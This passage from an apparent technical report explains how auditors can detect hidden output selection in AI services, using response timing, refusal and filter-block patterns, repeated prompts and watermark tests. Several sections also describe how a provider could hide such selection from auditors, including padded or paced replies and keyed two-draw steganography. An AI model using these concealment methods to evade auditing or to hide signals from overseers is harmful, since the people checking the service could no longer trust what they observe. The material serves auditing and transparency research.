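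Slow responses alone don't prove retries. *Copilot Arena* models response times with a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. If the logarithm of the response time has a standard deviation of 0.25, only about 0.3% of ordinary requests take more than twice the median. If it is 0.5, about 8% do, about as many as a retry loop with a 92% pass rate would produce. The auditor should therefore look for a separate second cluster of slower responses, and check whether responses on the suspected topic fall into it more often.

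Testing when the server has little traffic also helps. Jacobson and colleagues propose a version of best-of-n that generates a second batch of drafts if the first scored poorly, but is less likely to do so if the first was slow. A service that used this method would generate fewer extra drafts under heavy load, when noise also makes them hardest to detect.

### What timing has already revealed

Nobody appears to have published a timing audit for hidden output selection, but the best example to follow is an audit of prompt caching, in which a server saves its prefill work on a prompt and reuses it for later prompts that start the same way. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025), Gu, Li and colleagues tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. They timed new random prompts and prompts that matched something they had just sent, which should take equally long unless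 the provider caches prompts. Each prompt was 5,000 random letters long, and each request asked for a single token, so the total response time equaled the time to first token.

Gu and colleagues collected 250 timings for each set in random order and compared them with a one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For every cutoff time, this test compares the share of requests in each set that had finished by then, and takes the largest gap in the expected direction. It doesn't assume that delays have a particular distribution, so it suits their long tails. They set the false-alarm rate at one in 100 million, and tightened it further when they ran several tests on one provider. With 250 timings per set, the standard approximation gives a minimum gap of about 27 percentage points to meet the basic threshold, compared with 11 points at the usual 5% level.

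Gu and colleagues detected caching at eight of the 17 providers they audited. At seven of these, including OpenAI's embedding service, different customers shared a cache, so one customer could in principle learn whether another had sent a particular prompt. For chat models from OpenAI and Anthropic, they found sharing only within an organization. This matched the companies' documentation, which is good evidence that the method works. A single test cost at most $8.44. At least five providers made changes after receiving the results.

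The same design would work for retries, comparing suspected prompts with matched neutral ones. If the service retries 20% of requests in one set and none in the other, the largest gap is about 20 points. With 250 timings per set, that gap would pass the 5% threshold but not the much stricter one, which would require about 460 per set for even a 50% chance of passing.

A negative result is harder to interpret, because a provider can have a known feature that affects its costs without leaving a stable timing signal. DeepSeek openly cached prompts and its API confirmed the cache hits, but Gu and colleagues found no significant timing difference, even when they looked for one in either direction. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (Song, Pang and colleagues, 2024) does report a difference at DeepSeek in August 2024, as well as clearly separate delays with documents of 12,000 to 24,000 tokens.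 The disagreement might come from the prompts, the date or the load on the server. Song and colleagues also found that the timing difference at OpenAI had become unstable by late December 2024, although the API still reported that caching was working.

A fast reply is ambiguous in a selection audit because the service might have reused its work on the prompt (the prefill) or returned a stored answer. To rule out a stored answer, Song and colleagues set a high temperature and checked that the answers differed. The model can still write something new when it reuses prefill work, whereas a stored answer would repeat.

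Timing can also reveal how a provider runs its models. Carlini and Nasr (2024), in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, measured how long three releases of GPT-4 took to produce their first 100 tokens on easy and hard requests. The June 2023 release was equally fast on both. A later preview of GPT-4 Turbo was 10% faster on easy requests, and the April 2024 release was twice as fast. OpenAI had evidently adopted methods that save time on predictable text. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) similarly concludes that a service's traffic patterns identify the whole deployed system, not only the model's architecture.

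NightVision, a method from Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, goes further and estimates a model's size. It sends very long prompts and asks for one token, so prefill accounts for most of the response time T. It then fits

T ≈ β × L × ℓ² × d + α

where ℓ is the prompt length, L is the model's depth (its number of layers) and d is its width (how many numbers represent each token inside the model). The constants β and α come from timing models of known size. NightVision estimates d separately from log-probabilities, solves the equation for L, and calculates the parameter count from L and d.

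For models with at least 3 billion parameters, the estimates of depth and parameter count were off by about 53% on average, assuming an accurate width. The best estimates, for Qwen2.5-7B, were off by 16% for depth and 14% for parameter count. For smaller models, the errors often exceeded 100%. Ellis and colleagues ran the models on their own hardware, sent one request at a time, turned reasoning off and averaged 100 trials per prompt length. They had not tested the timing method across varied serving environments, where the errors could well be larger.

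Estimates of model size that are off by 53% on average are too imprecise to verify which model a service runs. An auditor looking for hidden routing has an easier task, because they can compare the service with itself without estimating size. If long prompts on a suspected topic consistently take less time than neutral prompts of the same length, the provider may be sending them to a smaller model. The prompts may instead have gone to faster or less busy hardware, so the auditor would need to look for a matching change in the answers.

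### Innocent reasons for a delay

At a current frontier service, hidden reasoning is the most likely innocent explanation for a slow first token. Before starting the visible answer, the model may write thousands of tokens that the user never sees. Harder questions tend to require more reasoning and longer answers, so the first-token delay can rise with answer length even without selection. Counting prompts help here too, because counting to 500 instead of 50 lengthens the answer but is hardly more difficult. Turning reasoning off is better, where the service allows it. A provider that bills for hidden tokens will usually report how many there were, though the auditor has to trust that number.

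The speed at which the visible text arrives is another clue. After hidden reasoning, the model still has to write the answer, so the text should arrive at the normal decoding speed. A finished answer can arrive almost at once, so if 500 tokens appear in a tenth of a second after a long wait, the service had already written them.

Content filters can cause the same burst. A filter that reads answers in blocks of 100 tokens would hold back the first block for about two seconds at 50 tokens a second, then release it all at once. The first-token delay would rise with answer length up to 100 tokens and then level off. If a layer waits for the whole answer, the delay keeps rising, so an auditor can distinguish the two by testing several lengths. A filter that holds the whole answer has the same timing as a retry loop in which every draft passes. They differ only when a draft fails. The retry loop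 then produces another draft, while the filter shows a notice or, if it checks in blocks, cuts the stream off.

Server load affects both parts of the wait. Jacobson and colleagues explain that new requests may have to queue when a server is full, and that decoding many requests together can slow down each token. In *Time Will Tell*, Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's time per token could more than double, while the network delay varied by only about 30%, so a faster internet connection won't remove most of the noise. Zhang and colleagues sent control requests every minute and used the median of the latest five to correct the other timings. An auditor can mix the same kind of control requests into the test.

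Timings from an earlier month are a poor substitute for these controls. Carlini and Nasr trained classifiers on timing patterns from four models and retested them over the following month. The classifiers for two Claude models kept working, but accuracy for GPT-3.5 suddenly fell to chance after about a month, and accuracy for GPT-4 gradually declined. They also noticed that Claude 3 sometimes sent several tokens in one network packet. An auditor who counted each packet as one token would measure false pauses and bursts.

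Speculative decoding is easy to confuse with output selection because it also rejects generated text. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the main model checks them all in one pass, which is much faster than generating them one at a time. The service keeps the proposed tokens up to the first rejection, replaces the rejected token and continues from there. Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024) write in *When Speculation Spills Secrets* that these methods make generation two to five times faster without reducing the model's accuracy.

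The standard rule for accepting tokens leaves the main model's output distribution unchanged. If the main model gives a token probability p and the draft model gives it probability q, the service accepts the proposed token with probability p/q, or always if p is larger than q. After a rejection, it draws a replacement from the tokens to which the draft model gave a lower probability than the main model did, in proportion to the difference p − q.

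In the Australian example, suppose the draft model gives Canberra 0.60, Sydney 0.30 and Melbourne 0.10, while the main model gives them 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. The service accepts every proposal of Canberra and half the proposals of Sydney and Melbourne. This produces Canberra 60% of the time, Sydney 15% and Melbourne 5%, and the service rejects the other 20% of proposals. It replaces every rejected proposal with Canberra, the only city still below its main-model probability, which brings Canberra to 80%. The user gets exactly the main model's distribution despite the rejections. A provider that loosened the acceptance rule to gain speed would change the distribution.

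Speculative decoding makes tokens arrive in clumps and speeds up predictable text. It can make two topics differ in total time without any retries if answers on one topic are harder to predict. But a rejected proposal adds only a fraction of a second, and the service can send accepted tokens immediately, so speculative decoding doesn't delay the first token until the last one is ready or add the duration of a whole answer.

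### How a provider can hide the signal

Researchers have developed several ways to disguise response times to protect users' privacy, and the same methods could hide output selection. Gu and colleagues suggest delaying the replies to cached prompts so the prompts look uncached. Yan and Zhang's system, *Mirage*, does this at the gateway, the point where text leaves the provider's system. When it detects signs that someone is probing the cache, it picks a realistic delay for the first token and shifts every later piece by the same amount. If it held back only the first token while the model kept writing, the accumulated text would come out in a burst.

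Carlini and Nasr propose sending tokens at a constant rate. At one token every 80 milliseconds, at least 90% of the packets carried real text, and the average token arrived only 4 to 13 milliseconds late. A provider could release a finished answer at a constant rate too, making it look as if the model were still writing it.

Pacing the text can't remove the wait for the first token, but faster hardware can shorten it. Suppose a provider generates four drafts in parallel at 500 tokens a second each and releases the chosen one at 50 tokens a second. The first token would appear after about 1.5 seconds for the 300-token answers in the earlier example, and after about 2.3 seconds for 600-token answers. If random noise has a standard deviation of one second, an auditor could still detect this difference with about 25 requests of each length. The provider could remove the difference for answers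 of these lengths by holding back every first token until three seconds had passed, a wait that users of reasoning models are already used to.

A provider can pad its response times with extra delay, but it can't use padding to fake a fast start. If a 2,000-token answer to a new prompt begins arriving half a second after the request, the service would have had to generate more than 4,000 tokens a second to finish the answer before sending it. Unless the provider has hardware that fast, an early first token is strong evidence that the service did not compare whole answers before replying. It could still have chosen among several versions of the opening sentence, which takes much less time.

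## Reading refusals, cut-off answers and error messages

When a service blocks an answer and has no other draft to send, the user gets a refusal, a cut-off answer or an error message. These replies are easier to notice than a delay or a shift in wording. But a refusal can come from the model's training, a filter that checked the prompt, or a filter that checked a finished draft. The service has discarded an answer only in the last case, so an auditor has to work out which component produced each refusal.

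### Error, canned and generated refusals

*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) divides refusals into three types. In an error refusal, the application or API returns a moderation-related error instead of an answer. In a canned refusal, a preset message replaces the model's reply. In a generated refusal, the model writes the message itself.

Error refusals show up in the auditor's logs. Noels and colleagues separate canned refusals from generated ones by counting identical texts. They class a refusal as canned if its exact wording appears in n or more responses, though they don't give the value of n, and they treat rarer refusals as generated. They take error and canned refusals as signs of a moderation rule outside the model, and generated refusals as a result of the model's training. But a moderation rule can react to the prompt or to the answer,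 so an error or a canned message doesn't by itself show that the service discarded a draft.

They applied this to 14 models, counting two versions of Gemini, by asking each to "Tell me about" 2,371 political figures in each of the six official UN languages it supported. About 5,200 of the 156,486 responses (3.3%) were refusals. Only DeepSeek and Gemini returned errors. The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT sent canned messages, and Baidu's Wenxiaoyan did so rarely. Every model also generated some refusals itself.

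The study also compared Gemini with its adjustable safety filters off and at their default setting. Gemini refused more often at the default setting, which Noels and colleagues attribute to the filters. However, they list the filters-off model as Gemini Exp 1114 and the default one as Gemini 1.5 Pro 002, so the model seems to have changed along with the filters. The breakdown of refusals by type still gives their explanation some support, because the default version returned far more errors, and a difference in training wouldn't explain those.

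DeepSeek made a cleaner comparison by testing its own models with and without its filter. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), adding the filter raised the share of rejected questions from 8.1% to 25.4% for DeepSeek-V3 and from 5.6% to 27.3% for DeepSeek-R1, on 1,120 safety questions in Chinese and English. The filter checks the user's message against a list of keywords. If it finds a match, the system sends the question and answer to DeepSeek-V3 for review and may then retract the exchange. Because DeepSeek publishes the weights of both models, an outsider can similarly compare a local copy with the live service.

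### Counting failures separately

Requests also fail for reasons unrelated to their content. In *EnigmaForge*, Eisner (2026) gave 25 models 600 harmless logic puzzles hidden in invented documents. Content filters blocked 155 of the requests to Claude Sonnet 5, and 157 of the requests to Kimi K3 failed in transmission, so the two models answered almost the same number of puzzles (445 and 443). An auditor who counted every missing answer as a refusal would have inferred a filter at Kimi, although the error records showed no sign of one.

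Claude Fable 5.1 had the most requests blocked, 585 of 600. On the 14 that got through, it scored at least 0.91 out of 1, so it could clearly solve puzzles of this kind. Claude Opus 5 answered none of the 120 puzzles in formal notation but answered some of those written as prose. Eisner concludes that the filters were reacting to the text of the input.

Error messages can also mislead readers about whether a filter blocked the prompt or the output. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) gives an example from Microsoft's Azure cloud, where a request failed with HTTP error code 400. Azure had blocked the request before the model wrote anything. The error message begins "The response was filtered", but later names the prompt as the trigger. The paper records such cases as refusals by the provider, separately from the model's own refusals.

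A count of refusals can hide which part of a service caused them. In a laboratory test reported in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) put filters around a small Qwen model and recorded what each layer did with 250 harmless prompts. With a filter on the input, 27 prompts went unanswered, 24 because of the filter and three because of the model. In a second design, the input filter blocked only the most suspicious prompts, and an output check screened the answers to doubtful ones. Ten prompts then went unanswered, one because of the input filter, six because of the output check and three because of the model. If a service used the same stock message for every block, an outsider could not tell input blocks from output blocks by reading the messages.

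Even the counts for the model were slightly wrong. A keyword-based detector found three refusals, but it had misclassified an ordinary answer to a question about pineapples joining political parties. Noels and colleagues used a language model to label refusals, and it similarly mislabeled a Gemini response stating that there were two famous people called Michael Collins. An auditor should read a sample of the labeled refusals before drawing conclusions from the totals.

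### Sending the same prompt again

An input filter with fixed rules checks the same text each time a prompt is repeated, so it should block every repeat or none. An output filter checks a different draft each time and may block some and pass others. Repeating a prompt in fresh conversations can therefore help tell the two apart.

Suppose an output filter blocks 60% of the drafts that a model writes for some prompt. If the prompt is sent five times, the chance that the filter blocks all five drafts is only 0.6⁵, or 7.8%. The table gives this chance for other block rates, and the number of repeats needed before the chance that all of them are blocked falls below 5%.

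| Share of drafts blocked | All five blocked | Some blocked, some not | None blocked | Repeats needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.2% | 83% | 17% | 3 |
| 60% | 7.8% | 91% | 1% | 6 |
| 90% | 59% | 41% | under 0.1% | 29 |
| 99% | 95% | 5% | under 0.1% | 299 |

If the same prompt is blocked on some attempts and answered on others, that is more informative than a uniform result, because it counts against an input filter with fixed rules. It doesn't quite exclude an input filter, since the provider might test different rules on different users or change them during the audit. If all five of five attempts are blocked, the cause could be an input filter, or an output filter that nearly every draft triggers.

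The drafts must vary for the test to work. At temperature 0 the model writes nearly the same draft each time, so an output filter will look like an input filter. The auditor should use an ordinary temperature and check that the service isn't returning stored replies.

Trained refusals are a bigger complication. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and had another model label each response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Across 20 combinations of temperature and random seed, the label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of prompts, depending on the model. With the temperature fixed at 1, it changed across five seeds for about 13% to 24% of prompts.

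So these models usually made the same decision all five times, and in most cases they refused. If an input filter always produces five refusals out of five, and a trained refusal does so for 76% to 87% of prompts, seeing five out of five multiplies the odds in favor of the filter by only about 1.2 or 1.3. Five refusals are stronger evidence of a filter on subjects where the model's decisions vary. In Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen found substantial instability in 89% of 112 copyright-related prompts but in none of 15 about self-harm. If a service refused every repeat of a copyright request that a reference model refused only half the time, the reference model's training wouldn't account for the difference.

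*Code as a Weapon* (2026) used retries and harmless control requests to investigate error messages. The study asked five models to say whether each of 6,675 prompts requested code or information. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, accessed through the marketplace OpenRouter, returned 131 errors. Eight cleared on a retry, and the other 123 persisted, each with the web error code 403 ("forbidden"). A single collection of 520 harmful requests accounted for 115 of the persistent errors. Harmless messages such as "Say OK" succeeded with the same account and model during the same period, which rules out an outage or a limit on the account. *Code as a Weapon* infers that the hosting provider filtered requests before they reached the model.

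The repeats alone wouldn't have been conclusive, because the study ran at temperature 0. The required reply format is better evidence. The model had to answer with one word, either CODE or KNOWLEDGE, so an output filter would have had almost nothing to flag unless it checked the model's hidden reasoning.

### Where five Chinese services block answers

*Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, by Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, is the most detailed study of blocking in live services. It was written for the February 2026 NDSS security symposium. The researchers tested Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen in March 2025. With three experts on information controls in China, they wrote 80 politically sensitive queries and put each into English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese. A program typed all 240 versions into each service's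 website, using a new chat every time, and repeated the whole set five times.

Ablove and colleagues also decrypted the traffic between their own browser and each service, so they could compare what arrived with what appeared on the screen. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi sent explicit codes when they blocked something, and Qwen's codes also specified whether it had blocked the input or the output. Doubao and Baidu-Chat sent no such codes, so the researchers relied on other signs, such as pop-up messages that suggested changing the subject and answers that the browser displayed only in part.

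All five services blocked some queries at the input stage and some answers at the output stage. DeepSeek, Kimi and Baidu-Chat also blocked queries after web search results had arrived but before the answer began. Baidu-Chat sometimes stopped just before the search results came back. The table shows how many of the 240 queries each service blocked at least once, and where most of its blocks occurred.

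| Service | Queries blocked at least once | Most common stage |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 186 | Output (79% of blocks) |
| Kimi | 117 | Output (53%) |
| DeepSeek | 88 | Output (62%) |
| Qwen | 62 | Input (74%) |
| Doubao | 14 | Input (89%) |

The results support the logic of the repetition test. Input blocks almost always recurred in every run. Qwen, for example, blocked 33 queries at the input stage 165 times, which is five out of five runs for each. Output blocks were much less regular. In 349 cases, a service blocked its answer to a query at least once, but it blocked the answer in all five runs in only 29 of those cases (8%). Kimi blocked its answers to 82 queries 203 times, an average of about two and a half runs out of five.

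An output filter can also block answers to some queries consistently. DeepSeek blocked its own answers to "Who is the leader of China?" in at least four of the five runs in every language. The answer naturally includes the name Xi Jinping, and Ablove and colleagues suggest that queries which reliably produce sensitive content are blocked more consistently. An auditor who saw only these repeated blocks could easily have mistaken the output filter for an input filter.

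In many of the output blocks, the withheld text had already reached the user's computer. Qwen, for example, sent a complete answer to the question about China's leader, and the page then showed only a content warning. Blocked answers from DeepSeek and Qwen were on average nearly as long as ordinary ones, while Kimi's broke off earlier. Baidu-Chat sent its answers in full but sometimes displayed only a word or two. The received text is direct proof that the model wrote an answer and the service withheld it, which the statistical tests can only suggest.

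This kind of proof requires access to the consumer app's traffic. An auditor with an API key can stream an answer and keep whatever arrives before it is cut off, but has no hidden copy to compare with a displayed one. A company may filter its app and its API differently, so a finding about one may not hold for the other. DeepSeek's input blocks appeared in the chat window without any warning, and Ablove and colleagues needed the traffic to distinguish them from output blocks and from refusals by the model.

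The web search is another source of variation. When input blocks are excluded, DeepSeek answered 88% of the time when it skipped the search and 22% when it completed one. The search may have made a block more likely, or the service may have searched more often on the most sensitive questions. Either way, an auditor who repeats a prompt should record whether the service searched, or turn searching off where possible.

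### Refusals in fixed words

Ablove and colleagues also found refusals that the models appeared to have generated, which complicate both the counting rule and the repetition test. DeepSeek gave the same two-sentence apology 36 times, word for word. Doubao, Kimi and Qwen also had fixed refusals. The affected queries produced a refusal in about three runs out of five on average, and none did so in every run.

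The traffic for DeepSeek's apology showed a fully generated answer with no sign of a block. The counting rule would still classify the apology as a canned filter message at any threshold up to 36, and the repetition test would then suggest an output filter, because the message appeared in only some runs. Training can teach a model to refuse in one fixed sentence, and ordinary sampling then determines whether it starts that sentence.

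With an open-weight model, an auditor can check whether a repeated refusal comes from the model or a filter by sending the same prompts to a local copy. If the copy writes the same sentence at about the same rate, a filter isn't needed to explain the refusal. With a closed model, the auditor can check the finish reason and whether the text arrives all at once, as a stored message can.

*Refusal-Gated Decoding*, by Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), describes a method that would mislead an auditor in another way. High temperatures make a model less likely to refuse harmful prompts. To prevent this, the service starts an answer by always taking the most likely token. If the text keeps matching known refusal openings, the service completes and returns it. Otherwise, it discards the text and samples a new answer at the high temperature. Across seven open-weight models at a temperature of 2, ordinary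 sampling preserved 91.9% of the refusals the models gave without randomness, and this method preserved 98.3%.

A user who repeats a refused prompt would get the same refusal every time, apart from small numerical fluctuations, even though no filter has read the prompt. An auditor can instead compare refusals across different prompts, because a stock message is the same whatever the user asked, while a refusal that the model writes will often mention the request. The method also discards text on every prompt it answers, but those answers have exactly the distribution of ordinary high-temperature sampling, so an auditor would find no trace of the discarding in their wording. The only trace would be a delay, which Howard and colleagues measured at 2.2% to 4.3% of the typical response time.

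### What retries do to the refusal rate

A retry loop removes most of the refusals that would reveal it. In the earlier example, with a 5% failure rate and three attempts, the user sees a refusal in only about 0.01% of requests. The same happens when a provider retries model refusals that the provider considers unnecessary. A very low refusal rate can indicate hidden retries.

A low refusal rate is a sign of hidden output selection only when compared with a reference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rejected 3.6% of the safety questions in *DeepSeek-R1*, and OpenAI's o1 rejected 50.4%, counting rejections by any filters the two companies had in place. Because services differ this much, a low rate could just mean that a developer trained its model to refuse less.

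The 0.01% figure also assumes that every request has the same 5% chance of failing on each attempt. Larsen's results suggest that most prompts produce the same decision nearly every time, so refusals are much more concentrated. Suppose a model always refuses 4% of prompts, refuses another 2% half the time, and answers the rest. Its overall refusal rate is 5%. With three attempts, the model still refuses the first group every time and the second group's refusal rate falls to 12.5%, so the overall rate drops only to 4.25%. An auditor comparing totals would need a very large sample to detect the difference.

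The borderline prompts show the effect much more clearly. If a reference model refuses a prompt with probability r, a service that allows m attempts refuses it with probability rᵐ. When the reference refuses a prompt half the time, a service that allows three attempts refuses it 12.5% of the time, and about 23 answers from each side are enough to detect the difference with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power. The auditor can find such prompts with the reference model before sending anything to the service.

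A lower temperature could also reduce refusals on some borderline prompts, but it tends to push each prompt toward the decision the model already favors, while retries lower the refusal rate on all of them. If the reference refuses a prompt 70% of the time, a lower temperature should usually raise that rate, whereas three attempts would cut it to 34%. An auditor should therefore include some prompts that the reference refuses more than half the time. If the service refuses those less often too, temperature is an unlikely explanation, though a version of the model with less safety training would produce the same pattern.

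Retries also change the results of the repetition test. If an output filter blocked 60% of drafts and the service allowed three attempts per request, only 22% of requests would end in a visible block. An auditor who sent the same request five times would see all five blocked in only about one audit in 2,000, and so might mistake a strict filter with retries for a lenient one without them.

### Answers that leave something out

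A service can also suppress a subject without refusing to discuss it. If it discards every draft that mentions a certain fact and returns one that doesn't, the user gets a normal answer with no error message, apology or abrupt ending.

Noels and colleagues tried to measure such omissions by comparing models. They had a language model read each description of a political figure and record any crimes, human rights violations or positive contributions it mentioned. They counted an omission when a model left out a point that at least 80% of the models mentioned. By this measure, for example, GPT-4o's English descriptions omitted at least one crime for 9% of 310 figures born in developed countries other than the United States.

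Short answers leave things out for ordinary reasons. Claude, Wenxiaoyan and YandexGPT had some of the highest omission rates and wrote the shortest answers, while DeepSeek's answers were nearly three times as long as Claude's. The standard for an omission also depends on agreement among the models, which was rare for some groups of figures. Only nine of the 57 figures born in China had an accusation on which 80% of the models agreed. Even a real omission could come from the training data, later training, a hidden instruction or the rejection of drafts.

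With a reference model, the auditor can instead use the earlier test for a missing answer, which gives much clearer evidence. If the reference mentions an accusation in 60% of its answers, an honest service would leave it out of four answers in a row only 2.6% of the time. For a closed model, the auditor doesn't have this rate, and rates from other companies' models are a poor substitute.

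## Selection rules that outputs alone cannot reveal

If a provider selects drafts for politeness or caution, an auditor can measure the effect on its answers. A provider can also select drafts with a secret key, a long random number that makes the choices look random to anyone who doesn't have it. An auditor can expose this selection by repeating prompts if the key ranks drafts the same way on every request, but if the ranking changes with each request, the text may contain no usable evidence of it.

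### Selecting for a watermark

A watermark is a statistical signal that a provider hides in its text so it can recognize the text later. Most text watermarks change how the service picks each token. *WaterMax* (Giboulot and Furon, 2024) instead leaves the model unchanged and selects among its drafts.

The service scores a draft by combining the key with each token and the five tokens before it, then turning each combination into a number that looks like a random draw from a normal distribution. It adds these numbers to get the draft's score and returns the draft with the highest score. Anyone with the key can later recompute a text's score, and a very high score marks the text as the service's own.

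Selecting among whole texts requires too many drafts to be practical. If the detector's false-alarm rate is α, it recognizes the best of n drafts with probability 1 − (1 − α)^n. At a false-alarm rate of one in a million, recognizing 96% of texts takes more than three million drafts of each. Giboulot and Furon therefore build the text in chunks. The service writes several versions of the next chunk, keeps the one with the highest score, and continues from there. For a 512-token text, nine chunks with 15 drafts each also reach 96%, and the service generates only as much text as 15 full drafts.

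In one benchmark, generating 296 texts of up to 256 tokens with ten drafts per chunk took about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, compared with about six minutes for two watermarks that alter the choice of tokens. An auditor might notice the extra time. But the service can send each chunk as soon as it has chosen it, so the first-token delay doesn't grow with the length of the answer. The text would arrive in bursts, as it does when a filter checks answers in blocks.

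Selection between two drafts leaves every answer's probability unchanged when averaged over all possible keys. With more drafts, common answers become slightly less likely, because identical drafts get identical scores and a duplicate doesn't improve an answer's chance of being selected. With four one-word drafts naming the capital of Australia, Canberra's share would average 69% instead of 80%. The loss is negligible for long chunks, which almost never repeat.

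A real service uses one key rather than averaging over many, so on a repeated prompt the same opening chunk gets the same score every time. For that prompt, WaterMax is ordinary best-of-n with an unusual scorer, and an auditor who repeatedly asks for short answers should see the same favorites. Researchers are still developing watermarks that leave the model untouched. *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* (2026) defines one for images that accesses the generator only through prompts and random seeds.

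### Two draws and a secret function

Steganography is the practice of hiding the existence of a message. Its researchers analyzed keyed selection long before language models, and the central result comes from *Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002). The sender wants to transmit one bit inside an innocent-looking text. A secret function assigns a 0 or a 1 to every possible text. The sender draws a text and sends it if it has the wanted bit. Otherwise, the sender draws a second text and sends it, whatever its bit.

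An AI service could do the same with two drafts. The bits might encode a customer's account number, for example, so that the provider could trace a leaked document.

Suppose the function never changes and splits the probability evenly between 0 and 1, and the service always draws once more if the first answer has a 0, keeping the second answer either way. An answer with a 1 can come out on the first draw, with its base probability p, or on the second, which happens half the time and adds p/2, so it becomes 1.5 times as likely. An answer with a 0 can come out only on the second draw, so it becomes half as likely.

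An auditor can detect this quickly by repeating a prompt, without knowing the function. If a prompt has two equally likely answers with different bits, selection raises the favored answer's probability from 50% to 75%, and about 29 replies are enough to detect the change with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power. If it has 20 equally likely answers, ten of them favored, a chi-squared test for uneven frequencies needs about 80 replies.

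Selection is harder to detect in longer answers because they rarely recur. If a prompt had a million equally likely answers, the selection would make matching pairs of replies 25% more common, and the auditor would need about 15,000 replies to detect the increase. No other feature of the text would help, because a selection function that behaves like coin flips is unrelated to length, tone or topic.

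### A fresh function for every answer

Hopper and colleagues' scheme changes the function each time. It uses a pseudorandom function, a keyed function whose values nobody without the key can distinguish from coin flips with a feasible amount of computing. The sender feeds it a counter along with the text, so the same text can have a 1 on one request and a 0 on the next.

In the Australian example, the first draft is Canberra 80% of the time, and the function accepts it in half of those cases, which contributes 40%. The service rejects half of all first drafts, and the second draft is Canberra in 80% of those cases, which contributes another 40%. The total is 80%, the same as the base probability. The same calculation shows that every other answer also keeps its base probability.

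An auditor then can't detect the selection from the text. Hopper and colleagues prove this by showing that any successful test could be used to attack the pseudorandom function. With truly random coin flips, the output has exactly the base distribution, so no test can work. A test that worked on the real scheme would therefore distinguish the pseudorandom function from coin flips, which nobody should be able to do. The proof holds even if the auditor can sample the plain source freely and choose the hidden messages, so a perfect reference model wouldn't help.

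The limit of two draws matters because a service that rejects Canberra while choosing a reply would reject it again on a redraw, so common answers would appear less often if the service kept trying. With a third draw, Canberra's average share would fall to about 77%, which an auditor could detect with roughly 1,800 replies. Hopper and colleagues let the sender draw as many times as the key had bits in the version they presented at the CRYPTO conference. The full version, which they describe as correcting a small error, allows two draws.

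The guarantee depends on several conditions:

- The draws must be independent. Hopper and colleagues worried about this because their source might be a person, but a server can easily run a model twice on the same prompt.
- The key must stay secret, and the counter must never repeat.
- The auditor's computing power must be limited. Kiayias, Raekow and colleagues (2009), in *Efficient Steganography with Provable Security Guarantees*, remove this condition for a single message by using a key whose length grows with the message. The remaining chance of detection is then as small as the sender likes, however much computing the auditor has.
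- The timing must look normal. Half of all requests need a second draft, so a service that draws them one after another would take about twice as long on those requests.

The receiver also needs variety in the text. A receiver with the key reads the right bit with probability 1/2 plus a quarter of the chance that two draws differ. That is close to 75% for long answers but only 58% when the question asks for the capital of Australia, and error-correcting codes have to fix the misread bits.

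Two draws are enough for secrecy but not necessary. In *Provable Secure Steganography Based on Adaptive Dynamic Sampling*, Pang and Bai (2025) have the sender draw several candidate tokens from a model's API and use the encrypted message to pick one. Because an encrypted message looks random, the choice among the candidates is effectively uniform and leaves the distribution unchanged. They report that 16 or fewer candidates per token can be enough.

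All of these schemes hide selection that has no overall effect on what the service writes. A provider could use them to trace customers or to signal to someone who has the key, but not to make answers recommend a product more often, because an auditor who counted recommendations could eventually see the increase.

### Testing services for watermarks

Most practical watermarks reuse their keys in a way that the two-draw scheme avoids. *TextSeal* (2026) explains that in standard Gumbel-max watermarking, the keyed function always returns the same value for a given candidate token and the few tokens before it. An auditor who recreates those preceding tokens should therefore see the same preferences again.

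Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks*, used this weakness to build tests for three families of watermark. The tests need only prompts and replies, not control over temperature or access to log-probabilities. All three families act during generation, so they are forms of steering, but the tests show what repeated queries can reveal about a secret key.

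A Red-Green watermark uses a key and the last few tokens to choose a "green" part of the vocabulary, then raises the probability of those tokens. To test for one, the auditor asks the model to complete a sentence that starts with words such as "I bought" and a repeated digit, choosing at random from four fruits. Changing the digit changes the green list, but changing the verb doesn't, because the verb is too far back. If the preference for a fruit shifts with the digit in the same way for every verb, the service probably has a watermark.

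In a Fixed-Sampling watermark, the service has a secret list of numbers and starts from a random place in it for each answer. Each starting place always gives the same answer to a given prompt, so a list of 256 numbers allows at most 256 different answers. An auditor asks for a story 1,000 times and counts the distinct openings. An ordinary model should produce 1,000, a service with a list of 256 numbers about 250, and one with a list of 2,048 numbers about 790.

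A Cache-Augmented watermark switches off when the same few tokens have appeared recently, which briefly reveals the model's ordinary behavior. The auditor has the model repeat an unusual string and then choose between two fruits. The auditor does this both while the string is in the cache and after the cache has cleared, then compares the two sets of choices.

On five open models from the Mistral and Llama families, the Red-Green test detected 54% to 100% of watermarks at the 5% level, depending on the model and the watermark's settings. On Qwen2-7B, it detected no watermarks in two of the eight settings. The published rates for a seventh model, Yi1.5-9B, can't all be right, because in three settings they are 0% at the 5% level and 100% at the stricter 1% level. Across all seven models, the Fixed-Sampling test detected every watermark in its family, and the Cache-Augmented test detected 56%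 to 100%. On models without watermarks, the false-alarm rates ranged from 0% to 10%.

Gloaguen and colleagues then ran the tests on three commercial services. The last three columns give the p-values.

| Watermark family | Replies | Estimated cost | GPT-4 | Claude 3 | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-Green | about 9,000 | under $3 | 0.998 | 0.638 | 0.683 |
| Fixed-Sampling | 1,000 | under $0.30 | 0.938 | 0.844 | 0.938 |
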